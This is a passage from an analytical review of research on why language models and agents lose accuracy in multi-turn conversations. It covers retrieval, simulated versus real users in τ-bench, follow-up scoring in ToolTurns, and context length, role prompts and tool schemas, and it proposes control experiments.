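Conversation can also change what an assistant finds. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system picks passages from a document collection and a model answers from them. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested this on 750 questions that each require several facts, using the FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED settings from "Lost in Conversation". Ten models answered with seven search methods and with no search, in 1.5 million simulated conversations.

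One question asks for the start date of the Real Housewives series set in the largest city of the state where the radio station WEKL broadcasts. In the conversation, the user first asks when "a certain series" started, and the search returns unrelated passages, including one about a Taiwanese temple. After the user names Real Housewives, the model wrongly gives the start date of the New York series. It works out that the state is Georgia and the city is Atlanta, and gives the right date, only after the user mentions WEKL in the fourth message.

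Each answer is scored from 0 to 100 by how many words it shares with the reference answer, and each conversation gets the score of its best answer. Even with that advantage, the average score with search fell from 43.6 on single questions to 38.5 in conversations, a loss of 5.1 points, or 11.7 per cent. Without search, it fell from 23.0 to 19.0.

Handa and Azad divide the loss into the cost of rewording the question as a list of pieces (FULL minus CONCAT) and the cost of spreading the pieces over turns (CONCAT minus SHARDED):

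| Search method | FULL score | Lost through rewording | Lost through turns | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| RAPTOR | 46.4 | 8.1 | −2.2 | 5.8 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| LightRAG | 36.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| ToG-2 | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| No search | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

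BM25 matches keywords, and the dense method compares texts by meaning. Both, like RAPTOR and HippoRAG2, search with the user's words more or less unchanged, and all four lose 7 to 12 points when the question becomes a list of conversational remarks. HippoRAG, LightRAG and ToG-2 first have a language model extract names or keywords, which rewording barely changes, and lose less than 3 points.

Averaged over the seven search methods, rewording the question as a list lowers accuracy by 5.8 points, and spreading the list over several turns recovers 0.6. In "Lost in Conversation", by contrast, most of the loss came from the turns. The results differ because every turn here triggers a new search. BM25 found 46 per cent of the necessary passages with the original question, 19 per cent with the list and 35 per cent over a whole conversation. The negative figures therefore combine any loss from the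 turns themselves with the gains from searching again and having several chances to answer.

To isolate that effect, Handa and Azad compared 54,876 pairs of single-question and conversation runs in which both runs had found every necessary passage. Models scored 73.7 on the single questions and 62.1 in the conversations, a loss of 11.6 points. Gemma 4 31B lost 4 points and Qwen3 14B lost 19. Handa and Azad conclude that models fail to combine evidence that arrives over several turns.

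A simpler reason may be that the model no longer has the evidence it needs. They describe a setup in which the model sees the messages so far and the passages from the current search, and they don't mention passages from earlier searches. If the system drops those, a fact found in the second turn is no longer in the context by the fourth unless the model repeated it or the search found it again. The remedy would then be to keep the passages in the context.

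The RECAP remedy, a final restatement of the whole request, was tested with three models that searched using only the latest message. It recovered 92 to 123 per cent of the loss for the three methods that extract names or keywords, but only 7 to 39 per cent for the other four, probably because the restated question was still a poor search query.

### What else disappears with the user

In the no-user mode of τ²-bench, the agent itself carries out steps such as restarting the phone, so it never has to wait for a user, reassure them or explain anything. In the mode with a user, the simulated customer carries out only one action per request, so the agent has to stop after each step for a report. Some customers are also hard to help, such as a 64-year-old retired librarian who is baffled by technical terms and worries about losing family photos when asked to restart the phone.

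Agents tended to do better with an easier persona, an office administrator who listens patiently. But on tasks without any persona, they did about as well as with the librarian, or worse. Each task had only one persona, assigned at random, so the three groups contain different tasks, which may explain some of the differences.

Real customers differ from both personas. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in all 165 shop and airline tasks of τ-bench, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the user than it did with people.

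People wrote shorter messages than simulated users and gave less information. About 29 per cent of people's turns were very short, compared with 1 per cent of turns by GPT-4o as the simulated user. About 15 per cent of people's turns were polite, compared with 49 per cent of GPT-4o's. A simulated customer might open with a name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a person would ask for help with a return. People also complained when something went wrong, while simulated users tended to try another approach. These differences make simulated users easier to serve, so the accuracy losses measured with them may be smaller than those with real customers.

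However, the 14-point difference probably overstates how much worse the agent served people. τ-bench compares the final database with a single expected result, so a conversation would fail if the participant accepted a sensible alternative. Participants judged 71 per cent of the failed conversations successful. They also judged 33 per cent of the conversations that passed to be failures or only partial successes, so the automatic score doesn't reliably show what customers think.

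*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller average difference. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played shop customers, with GPT-4o as the agent. The 18 tasks covered six levels of difficulty, set by how many of five runs with a simulated user had succeeded, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50 per cent by design. With American participants it was 45.2 per cent.

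The differences at particular levels were larger. Tasks that had never succeeded with a simulated user succeeded 31 per cent of the time with people, and those that had succeeded in three runs out of five succeeded 39 per cent of the time. Some of the first difference would be expected even if the change of user had no effect. A task with a true success rate of 30 per cent will fail five times in a row about one time in six, so it could fail every original run and then succeed in later ones.

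The agent's success rate also varied between groups of people, from 50.6 per cent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English to 39.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A gap measured with one simulated customer does not show this difference.

### Mistakes by simulated users

A simulated user's mistakes can cause the agent to fail. These failures occur only in runs with a user, so they widen the accuracy gap between those runs and runs without one.

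Two annotators read each of a set of τ²-bench conversations between GPT-4.1 as agent and GPT-4.1 as user. They distinguished critical errors, which made the task impossible, from harmless ones:

| Tasks | Conversations | With any user error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

In one shop conversation, the customer confirmed a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the change. In an airline conversation, the customer was supposed to ask for a human agent if a flight was unavailable, but accepted a search for other flights. In all eight errors in the telecom conversations, the customer signalled a transfer to a human before the agent had made it.

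Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate in telecom to the customers' tools, which tie what the customers report to the state of the phone. Critical errors occurred in three of 50 conversations, so they could account for at most about 6 of the 18 points GPT-4.1 lost. With so few cases, though, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 to 17 per cent.

Other mistakes by the simulated user make the agent's job easier. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models take turns as the user in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family. A language model checked whether each user had followed its instructions. In 24 per cent of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the user had broken at least one instruction.

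The simulated customers' most common fault was giving information too early. One telecom customer opened with a name and phone number, although the instructions were to wait until the agent asked. This changed the agent's success rate by about 4 points on average, and in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call. Customers strayed from their goal less often, but this lowered success by about 52 points. Some customers also reported things that had not happened. One played by Gemma 26B wrote that it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode.

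Changing only the model that plays the user can therefore change the agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues tried four models in that role on the shop tasks, and the AppWorld-UL researchers tried three:

| Tasks | Agent | Models playing the user | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench shop | GPT-4o | 4 | 67.0 | 75.9 |
| τ²-bench shop | GPT-5.5 | 7 | 58.8 | 88.6 |
| τ²-bench airline | GPT-5.5 | 7 | 64.0 | 92.0 |
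| τ²-bench telecom | GPT-5.5 | 7 | 83.3 | 96.5 |
| AppWorld-UL | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 39.2 | 44.5 |

A score without a user doesn't depend on who plays the user, so each point in these ranges would change the gap by a point. Jain and Sandhu ran each task once per user, and chance alone could produce a spread of up to about 7 points among seven users on the telecom tasks and about 11 on the shop tasks. The 30-point range on the shop tasks is much larger than that.

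The simulated user has the smallest role in AppWorld-UL, where it can only answer questions from a fixed list. Its researchers judged 4 of the user's 312 replies wrong. King and Flanigan get a similar result by having the simulated user check and correct each reply before sending it. Reviewers found no fault in 97.5 per cent of conversations with this step and 82.5 per cent without it. Users controlled this tightly are more predictable than real ones.

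The telecom scores also limit how large the gap can be for newer models. Even if GPT-5.5 repaired every phone without a user, it would lose only 3.5 points in conversation with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the simulated customer it does best with, and about 17 with Gemma 26B. The models that dropped 18 and 25 points in τ²-bench succeeded with a customer less than half the time, and GPT-5.5 fails too rarely on these tasks to have a gap that large.

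## First requests and follow-up requests in the same dialogue

Researchers can also look for a loss within a single dialogue by scoring the response to each request separately and checking whether later responses score lower than the first. This doesn't require testing the requests in isolation, but the later requests differ from the first, so the comparison is not paired.

### ToolTurns

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) uses this design on 2,620 problems. In one, the user has heard about a big game and asks when it is. The agent has 48 functions from a basketball database, a web search tool and a geographic database, but it must first find out that the user means a Lakers game in October. After it answers, the user asks two follow-up questions, one after the other, so every dialogue has three scored requests.

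Qwen3 32B simulates the user and sees the conversation but not the tool calls. It then checks each of its messages for eleven faults, such as ignoring what the assistant wrote, and rewrites the faulty ones. In a separate trial, it rewrote 42 per cent of 1,272 messages. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs, people preferred the rewritten message 63 per cent of the time.

GPT-OSS 120B judges whether each answer fully met the request. These are the percentages of requests that succeeded, along with the percentage of dialogues in which all three did:

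| Agent | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | Product of the three | All three succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 33.5 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 31.1 | 37.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 30.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7 | 63.9 | 62.0 | 26.8 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 67.6 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 65.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 22.6 | 29.0 |
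| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 17.9 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 18.3 | 25.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65.2 | 51.5 | 49.0 | 16.5 | 24.9 |

All nine agents did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request. The average success rate fell from 67.9 per cent to 59.7 on the first follow-up and 59.0 on the second, so nearly all the loss came at the first follow-up.

### Three successes in a row

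Gholami and colleagues lead with two figures: the best agent resolves 69.6 per cent of requests but completes only 39.8 per cent of dialogues. Both belong to Claude Opus 4.8, so they can be compared directly. The 30-point difference may look like damage done by the conversation, but three successes in a row are always less likely than one. If each request succeeded independently 69.6 per cent of the time, all three would succeed in

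$$0.696^3 \approx 0.34$$

or 34 per cent of dialogues. Multiplying Claude's three separate scores gives almost the same answer, 33.5 per cent. Claude therefore completed about 6 points more dialogues than independent requests would predict, and the other eight agents beat their own predictions by 6 to 8 points.

Successes cluster in the same dialogues when some dialogues are easier than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each dialogue has three requests and that an agent succeeds on 90 per cent of requests in the easy half of the dialogues and 40 per cent in the hard half. It resolves 65 per cent of requests overall, and cubing that rate gives a predicted completion rate of 27 per cent of dialogues. The agent completes 40 per cent, although no request affects the next.

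Longer tasks show the same pattern. In *EvoGenUI-Bench* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026), models built a small web page and then revised it four times. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 74.9 per cent of turns and all five turns in 37.3 per cent of tasks. If the turns had been independent, it would have passed all five in 23.4 per cent of tasks. All eight models passed all five turns more often than independence would predict.

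The whole-dialogue score is still useful to a company because it measures how often a customer with three requests gets all of them met. But the evidence in ToolTurns that dialogue lowers accuracy is the drop from the first request to the follow-ups, not the gap between the whole-dialogue and per-request scores. That drop has several possible explanations.

### Why a later request can score lower

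A follow-up request may simply be harder than the first. In EvoGenUI-Bench it is harder by design, because each revision has to satisfy the new request and keep everything that worked before. Peng and colleagues examined 110 cases where a model failed a turn after passing the previous one. In 58 cases the model had broken something that worked, and in the other 52 it had only failed to meet the new request.

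In ToolTurns, follow-ups could be easier or harder than first requests. The first request is deliberately vague, while each follow-up is supposed to need only one function, which should make follow-ups easier. But the simulated user writes follow-ups from descriptions of the functions, without seeing the data those functions return, so a reasonable question may have no answer. Follow-ups also differ between agents because they depend on each agent's earlier answers.

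An earlier mistake may also affect later requests. GPT-OSS couldn't find the Lakers' schedule, so it made one up, including a home game on 25 October. The simulated user accepted the schedule and asked when that game started. GPT-OSS failed all three requests in that dialogue.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from patients' medical questions, tries to measure this effect by comparing the rate of wrong answers after a wrong answer with the rate after a correct one. A high ratio is supposed to show that errors compound, but the ratio can be high even when no error carries forward. In the invented example above, 53 per cent of answers that follow a wrong answer are wrong, compared with 25 per cent of those that follow a correct one, only because wrong answers are more common in hard dialogues.

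The conversation may also lower accuracy, through its length or the model's own earlier text. ToolTurns does not measure this effect well because the first request often takes several turns. Before naming a date, for example, the agent may have asked which sport the user meant and received an answer. Measuring the drop in accuracy from the first request to the first follow-up therefore partly means comparing a short conversation with a longer one.

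Finally, the scoring can create a decline because the judge sees only the tool results for the current request. In one dialogue, Gemma 4 correctly reported that a user's digital wallet held 2.5 ether and 3,000 units of another currency. When the user asked for a breakdown, a different function returned an empty list and Gemma repeated the earlier figures. The judge called them fabricated because it wasn't shown the earlier tool result. Gemma's answer may still have been inadequate, since it didn't mention that the two functions disagreed.

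Gholami and colleagues state that the lower follow-up scores do not isolate an effect of conversation, and they haven't measured how much the missing evidence matters. Their figures allow a rough estimate. The judge's explanations included allegations of unsupported content for 7.3 per cent of failed first requests and 16.5 per cent of failed follow-ups, or about 2 in every 100 first requests and 7 in every 100 follow-ups overall. If every allegation were mistaken and the answers were right, correcting the scores would remove about half of the 8.5-point average decline. Some allegations are surely justified, as with the Lakers schedule, so the real share is probably smaller.

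GPT-OSS's accuracy fell the most, by 16 points between the first request and the second follow-up, but in 56 per cent of its dialogues it wrote an answer as plain text instead of calling the function that closes a request. The software treated the text as a message to the user, who kept replying. As a result, the judge in the Lakers dialogue compared a question about the starting time with an answer about food. GPT-5.4-mini fell by only 2 points, mainly because its accuracy on first requests was already low. It handled 28 per cent of first requests without looking anything up, and succeeded on 44 per cent of those.

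Turn-by-turn scores also need graders who agree about individual turns. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in crisis, tried scoring each turn but dropped the measure. Clinicians' agreement on individual turns was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.03), although they agreed fairly well when grading the last reply (0.64).

### Rerunning the follow-up

Two extra runs would separate the explanations. A tester could ask each follow-up alone, reworded so that it makes sense without the conversation, and could also ask it after a history in which every earlier answer is correct. Let *f* be the score on first requests, *a* the score on follow-ups asked alone, *c* the score after a correct history, and *o* the score after the model's own history. Then

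$$f - o = (f - a) + (a - c) + (c - o)$$

The first difference on the right measures how much harder the follow-ups are, the second measures the effect of the conversation, and the third measures the effect of the model's own earlier mistakes. ToolTurns reports only *f* and *o*.

Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *MT-Eval*, measured the other three scores on tasks where the user adds a condition to an instruction at each turn. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10:

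| Model | Asked alone (*a*) | Correct history (*c*) | Own history (*o*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.46 | 7.86 | 7.85 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.48 | 7.17 | 6.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.00 | 7.38 | 6.58 |
| Vicuna 13B | 6.66 | 7.15 | 6.37 |
| Qwen 14B | 6.58 | 6.95 | 6.11 |

Mixtral's score fell by 0.71 in conversation. A drop of 0.31 remained when the history contained correct answers, and the other 0.40 came from its own earlier replies. The three models below it did better after a correct history than with no history, probably because good earlier answers work as examples. For GPT-4, the correct history was nearly the same as its own, since the correct answers were GPT-4 outputs that people had checked. These models are old, but the method would work as well today.

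Kwan and colleagues left out questions that build on the assistant's previous answer, because they saw no way to turn them into an equivalent single message. Most ToolTurns follow-ups are of this kind. A tester could avoid this problem by copying the necessary fact into the question, for example by asking when the Lakers' game on a given date starts.

Some evaluations use only the correct history. In one test, *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of how to choose a model for each tool call, starts every turn from the correct earlier messages and data, so an early mistake cannot affect a later score. This gives *c* but does not measure the ability to recover from mistakes, which a real assistant needs.

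Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, take the other route and turn dialogues back into single messages. In one of their dialogues, a beginner wants a spreadsheet for tracking stock, then adds barcode scanning, several locations and demand forecasting, and finally asks for a plan to build it all within a couple of months. The right reply is that the project has become far too big. For dialogues that a model consistently failed, they put all the user's facts and the final question into one message. They did the same with dialogues it consistently passed, as a control:

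| What the dialogue tests | Failures that passed as one message | Passes that still passed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of details that change | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| Combining limits given at different turns | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| Putting a firm rule above a preference | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| Noticing that a project has grown too big | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| Returning to a decision the user skipped | 1.6% | 13.6% |

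In the first two rows, the conversation seems to have caused most of the failures. In the last row, the single message is a poor baseline because rewriting the dialogues made the task harder. In the control, 19 of the 22 dialogues that had passed failed as one message. The fact that only 1 of the 64 failures recovered is therefore not good evidence that the questions are just hard.

A single rerun is also noisy. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* repeated 60 of its edited conversations twice more at a temperature of 0, and only 43 changed the score in the same direction, or left it unchanged, all three times. Each of the extra runs would therefore need several repeats.

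### A length rule, a choice of tool and a reservation

Myung built single-message counterparts from the start, for three tasks. In the first, the user sets a limit of five sentences per answer and later asks something that invites a long reply. In the second, the model chooses which of six tools, such as weather or stocks, a request needs. The third is the restaurant reservation task that also tested customers who change their mind. GPT-5 wrote about 100 single messages and 100 conversations for each task. These are the percentages correct in a single message and in conversation:

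| Model | Length rule | Tool choice | Reservation details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 → 63 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 → 24 | 100 → 93 | 96 → 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 → 89 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92 → 33 | 100 → 98 | 92 → 79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 84 → 32 | 100 → 58 | 97 → 83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83 → 27 | 100 → 89 | 98 → 88 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92 → 54 | 100 → 47 | 100 → 89 |
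| Ministral 8B | 27 → 11 | 99 → 37 | 100 → 88 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58 → 20 | 100 → 71 | 100 → 89 |
| Average | 80 → 39 | 100 → 77 | 98 → 86 |

Myung describes each item as having two versions, but the printed prompts generate the single messages and the conversations separately. The two versions may therefore share a topic or type of request but ask different questions, so some of the accuracy gaps could come from differences in difficulty.

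Accuracy falls most on the length rule, by 41 points, because the model has to keep applying it long after the user stated it. In the single-message version, the rule comes right before the question. In one conversation, the user asks for the entire rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire after ten unrelated turns, and the model writes thirteen sentences. Some failures are arguable, since a user who asks for a whole story in detail could be lifting the limit.

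Myung concludes that the length of the conversation isn't the main cause of the accuracy loss, partly because accuracy on the tool task peaks at 96 per cent at ten turns. On the length rule, however, accuracy fell unevenly from 40 per cent at five turns to 25 per cent at eleven, so conversation length may have a modest effect.

When choosing a tool, a model can ignore everything before the last message, because that message names what the user wants. The three commercial models and Gemma mostly did this, but the others were often distracted by the earlier topics. Average accuracy was 98 per cent when the conversation involved two tools and 64 per cent when it involved five. The conversations contain no assistant replies, so the earlier requests look unanswered, which a real booking assistant would rarely face. A model that sees a question about a share price followed by one about the weather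 might pick the stock tool because the first question is still open.

Accuracy drops least on reservation details, by 12 points, because the answer is only a date, a time and a party size, which the user states outright. In conversation, the models all score between 79 and 89 per cent, although they range from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o. Faulty answer keys could explain this by capping every model's score. Myung checked only a sample of the keys by hand, and one printed example looks wrong. The user books for 7 pm and mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm, but the example lists 6 pm as the correct time and 7 pm as the model's mistake. The two columns may be swapped, but if the key is wrong, some of the 12-point drop does not come from the models' errors.

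## Separating the effects of context length, role prompt and tools

BOULDER and the study of changing requests seem to give conflicting results on whether extra turns lower accuracy. When Kartáč and colleagues put a few short turns before a travel question in BOULDER, every model's average score fell by about 12 points or more. When Tack and colleagues made GPT 5.1's maths conversations three turns longer by having the user repeat messages, accuracy barely changed. If extra turns don't lower accuracy in themselves, more of BOULDER's loss must come from context length, the role prompt or the tools.

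### Extra turns

BOULDER compares a single message with a conversation, while Tack and colleagues compare four turns with seven. Both results would occur if accuracy fell at the second turn and then stayed level.

Rodionov and colleagues gave five reasoning models a problem alone and then as the second message of a chat that had opened with an unrelated problem. Accuracy fell in all ten comparisons, by an average of 3.2 points on olympiad maths and 4.4 on graduate-level science questions. One irrelevant turn therefore lowers accuracy even when a model can reason in a separate trace.

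The evidence that later turns don't lower accuracy is also weaker than it looks. Tack and colleagues compared 87.0 with 87.5 per cent on 200 problems, where chance alone could produce a difference of 6 or 7 points. The three repeated turns could therefore have lowered accuracy by up to about 6 points without being detected. The problems were also easy. When Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 olympiad problems 50 times each, a long irrelevant passage hurt performance mostly on the medium and hard ones, so grade-school maths is a poor test for a small loss.

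### Data position, reasoning traces and earlier replies

Other differences between the experiments might matter. In BOULDER, adding turns also moved the data into the system prompt and put the question in the customer's words, while repeating a message in a maths conversation does neither.

If moving the data into the system prompt caused BOULDER's loss, a one-turn version with the data there should lose about as much. The single-turn dialogue is such a version, although it also contains the travel assistant's instructions. Excluding the walking routes, which seem to be faulty in that version, Mistral Small scored 0.88 in the isolated baseline, 0.57 with earlier turns added, and 0.57 in the single-turn dialogue. Most of its apparent loss from turns therefore probably comes from the position of the data or the wording of the question.

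Qwen3 235B shows a different pattern, scoring 0.98, 0.85 and 0.93 in the same three conditions. The move, the wording and the instructions together lowered its score by about 5 points, compared with 13 when the turns were added. Position probably explains no more than about a third of its loss.

A reasoning trace may also protect accuracy. GPT 5.1 had one in the repeated-message test, while BOULDER's models did not. Models with traces lost 3 to 4 points after an unrelated problem, much less than BOULDER's models lost. But the tasks differ, and Tack and colleagues found that switching off GPT 5.1's trace made little difference in conversations with six changes of request. Nobody has rerun the repeated-message test without a trace, which would be a simple way to check.

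The assistant's earlier messages are the third difference. BOULDER's fixed history contains one or two chatty sentences per reply, and a model may continue in that style. In the maths conversations, GPT 5.1 wrote its own replies, and each repeated message gave it another try at a problem it had just worked on. Tack and colleagues also found that, on database queries, four open models wrote longer replies in conversation than to a single message, whereas replies in BOULDER were shorter in conversation.

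A tester could check whether models imitate their earlier replies by keeping BOULDER's customer messages and writing the earlier assistant replies in three styles, namely chatty, with full working shown, and a bare acknowledgement. If replies with full working raised accuracy on the last question, imitation would account for much of the accuracy loss.

The results are compatible if the first extra turn lowers accuracy and later turns have little effect unless they change the request. Even then, BOULDER would overstate how much accuracy models such as Mistral Small lose from extra turns, because the data moved when the turns were added.

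### How much text a booking dialogue adds

Kartáč and colleagues print enough of their prompts to estimate the token count roughly. Each train record has about 235 characters, so the 59 trains in the Broxbourne question take up about 14,000 characters, or very roughly 4,500 tokens. The system prompt adds about 600 tokens, and the seven tool schemas and the earlier messages add perhaps another 1,000 to 1,500.

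The whole dialogue is therefore about 6,500 tokens long. The isolated baseline contains the same trains and already has 4,500 tokens, so the dialogue adds only about 2,000. For a hotel question, the baseline holds the details of a single hotel, so the relative increase is much larger, but the total is still small by current standards.

### Lengthening the input with the question fixed

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split each problem into evidence and a question and put filler between them. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could recite the evidence and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems. Its accuracy on those 970 still fell by 24.2 per cent. On grade-school maths, Mistral 7B scored 70.6 with no filler and 49.3 with only 3,750 tokens of essays as filler.

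To remove distraction, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces. In a further test, they masked the filler, which hid it from the model but left a gap of the same length between evidence and question. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 points with 30,000 masked tokens, and they conclude that context length alone lowers accuracy.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this. Long runs of spaces or gaps are very rare in training, so a loss in either condition may come from the unfamiliar input. Liu hid a sentence containing a secret code in a long text and asked for the code. Qwen2.5 1.5B found it at least 96 per cent of the time with 32,000 tokens of readable filler, but only about half the time when the same filler was masked.

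Liu's main experiment tests whether a model can find a fact, which is easier than reasoning with it. Liu tried readable filler on general-knowledge questions only up to 4,096 tokens. Liu treats masking as the only remaining evidence for a pure length effect, but that doesn't explain why Mistral lost accuracy with ordinary essays.

Stronger models lose less accuracy when irrelevant text lengthens the context. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They tested eight models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, which makes the results easier to compare with BOULDER's. Average accuracy changed by 2.1 points or less in 27 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark.

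These are some of the results, with scores in per cent:

| Study | Model | Added text | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, maths | Mistral 7B | 3,750 tokens of essays | 70.6 | 49.3 |
| Du and colleagues, maths | GPT-4o | 7,500 tokens of spaces | 87.8 | 80.8 |
| Liu, general knowledge | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Readable filler, 4,096 tokens | 59.1 | 57.5 |
| Liu, general knowledge | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Spaces, 4,096 tokens | 59.1 | 36.0 |
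| Zhang and colleagues, mixed subjects | GPT-5.4 | 10,000 tokens of made-up words | 81.2 | 79.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, mixed subjects | Mistral Large 3 | 10,000 tokens of made-up words | 74.9 | 71.3 |

Some figures in this literature are doubtful. Du and colleagues report that a Claude model dropped 67.6 points on general knowledge with 30,000 spaces added, which would leave it at 14.6 per cent. Guessing among four options would score about 25 per cent, so the model was probably refusing or answering in a form the scorer couldn't read. The Claude figures for two unrelated tasks are also identical at every length, which looks like a copying mistake.

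Smaller comparisons, like the table, suggest that the effect of a longer context depends on the task and the filler. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) found broadly similar success rates after more than doubling the input with lines about green grass and blue sky. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), irrelevant text clearly lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages, but had little effect on SQuAD, where one passage contains the answer.

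*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tested four kinds of padding, each before and after the question. The added length did not generally lower accuracy, but English padding sharply lowered some models' accuracy on questions about Korean spelling.

Text that gives conflicting answers lowers accuracy far more than neutral text. When Liu filled the context with sentences in the same form as the one containing the code, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 tokens or more. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same name, while sentences that shared only the form had little effect.

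A list of 59 trains adds mostly harmless context, since each train has its own number and times. When a customer asks for New York and then Brooklyn, the added context is harmful because the conversation now holds two values for the same detail. This fits the finding that changes of request reduce accuracy more than repeated messages do.

The size of this effect also depends on the setup. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) replaced competing passages with unrelated ones. This raised a Qwen model's exact-match score by 4.5 points with 50-word passages but did not raise it with 80-word ones.

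About 2,000 extra tokens are therefore unlikely to explain much of the loss in models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results for Mistral 7B make it plausible that the extra length directly lowers accuracy in a model the size of Qwen3 4B. Length may also lower accuracy indirectly by shortening the model's reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues found that a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5 27B's reasoning traces by 18 per cent.

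### A control with neutral text

To measure the effect of length in BOULDER, a tester could count the tokens the dialogue adds and put the same amount of unrelated text before the isolated question. The filler should be ordinary prose, because spaces and masked gaps have effects of their own. It should not mention restaurants, trains, prices or times that the model could confuse with the data.

One filler text is not enough to measure the effect of context length. Zhang and colleagues averaged over ten different contexts for each question. They also found that as few as 10 made-up words changed the answers to some questions, so a result from a single text may depend more on that text than on its length.

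### Role prompts and reply length

The direct evidence on role prompts is BOULDER's rerun with two added sentences, in which the stronger models lost little accuracy. Kartáč and colleagues also cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, which found that an assigned persona can bias a model's reasoning.

One of the two sentences sets a persona and the other sets a tone. Because they always appear together, nobody can tell which one matters. A tester could try each sentence alone, then try two unrelated sentences of the same length in their place, since even a few irrelevant words can change some answers.

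Testing whether the role prompt lowers accuracy only by shortening replies requires holding reply length constant, which is difficult. Comparing only replies of similar length would mislead, because hard questions tend to get long replies. Asking for more thought doesn't work either, since the models tested in BOULDER wrote no more when told to take their time.

A better control would require the model to write out the same amount of calculation with and without the role. It could write, say, 200 to 300 words in a marked section, which the software removes before the customer sees the reply. The tester would then check that the average lengths match. If the accuracy loss disappeared, the role had been lowering accuracy by making replies shorter. Any remaining loss would mean that the role affects the reasoning in some other way.

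Rodionov and colleagues' experiments suggest that context length will not explain all of the lost accuracy. They took solutions that Gemma 4 31B had written after a long irrelevant passage and added a line telling the model to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0 to 68.3 per cent when the passage stayed in place and to 71.8 per cent when it was removed, close to the 72.7 per cent the model scored on the problems alone.

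They also trained Olmo 3 7B to keep reasoning at full length despite irrelevant text. After 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation, its reasoning traces were 91 per cent of their normal length, but its accuracy fell from 96.1 to 89.8 per cent.

### Tool schemas and the duty to call tools

The evidence on tools is mixed. Removing them helped some of BOULDER's models, and adding an unnecessary tool made many correct answers wrong in *When Tools Get in the Way*. But agents in τ²-bench did better working alone with 43 tools than serving a customer with 13, so a long list of tools does not necessarily hurt a model's performance severely when it has the facts it needs.

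A tool can affect an answer in at least three ways. Its schema makes the input longer, the schema's content may suggest that the answer has to come from a tool, and the model has to decide whether to write a reply or a call. Four versions of the same question separate them:

| Version | In the prompt | Calls possible | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | Nothing extra | No | – |
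| Neutral text | Prose as long as the schemas | No | Length |
| Calls disabled | The schemas | No | The schemas' content |
| Calls allowed | The schemas | Yes | The choice between replying and calling |

In the third version, the instructions should tell the model that it can't call a tool for this reply. A developer's interface may also offer a setting that forbids calls, but the tester would have to check the token count to confirm that the schemas are still in the prompt.

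The fourth version needs a rule for replies that consist of a tool call. Counting them all as wrong would exaggerate the loss of accuracy, because a model might search for the trains again and then answer correctly. It would be fairer to run the call, let the model continue, and report how often models replied with a call.

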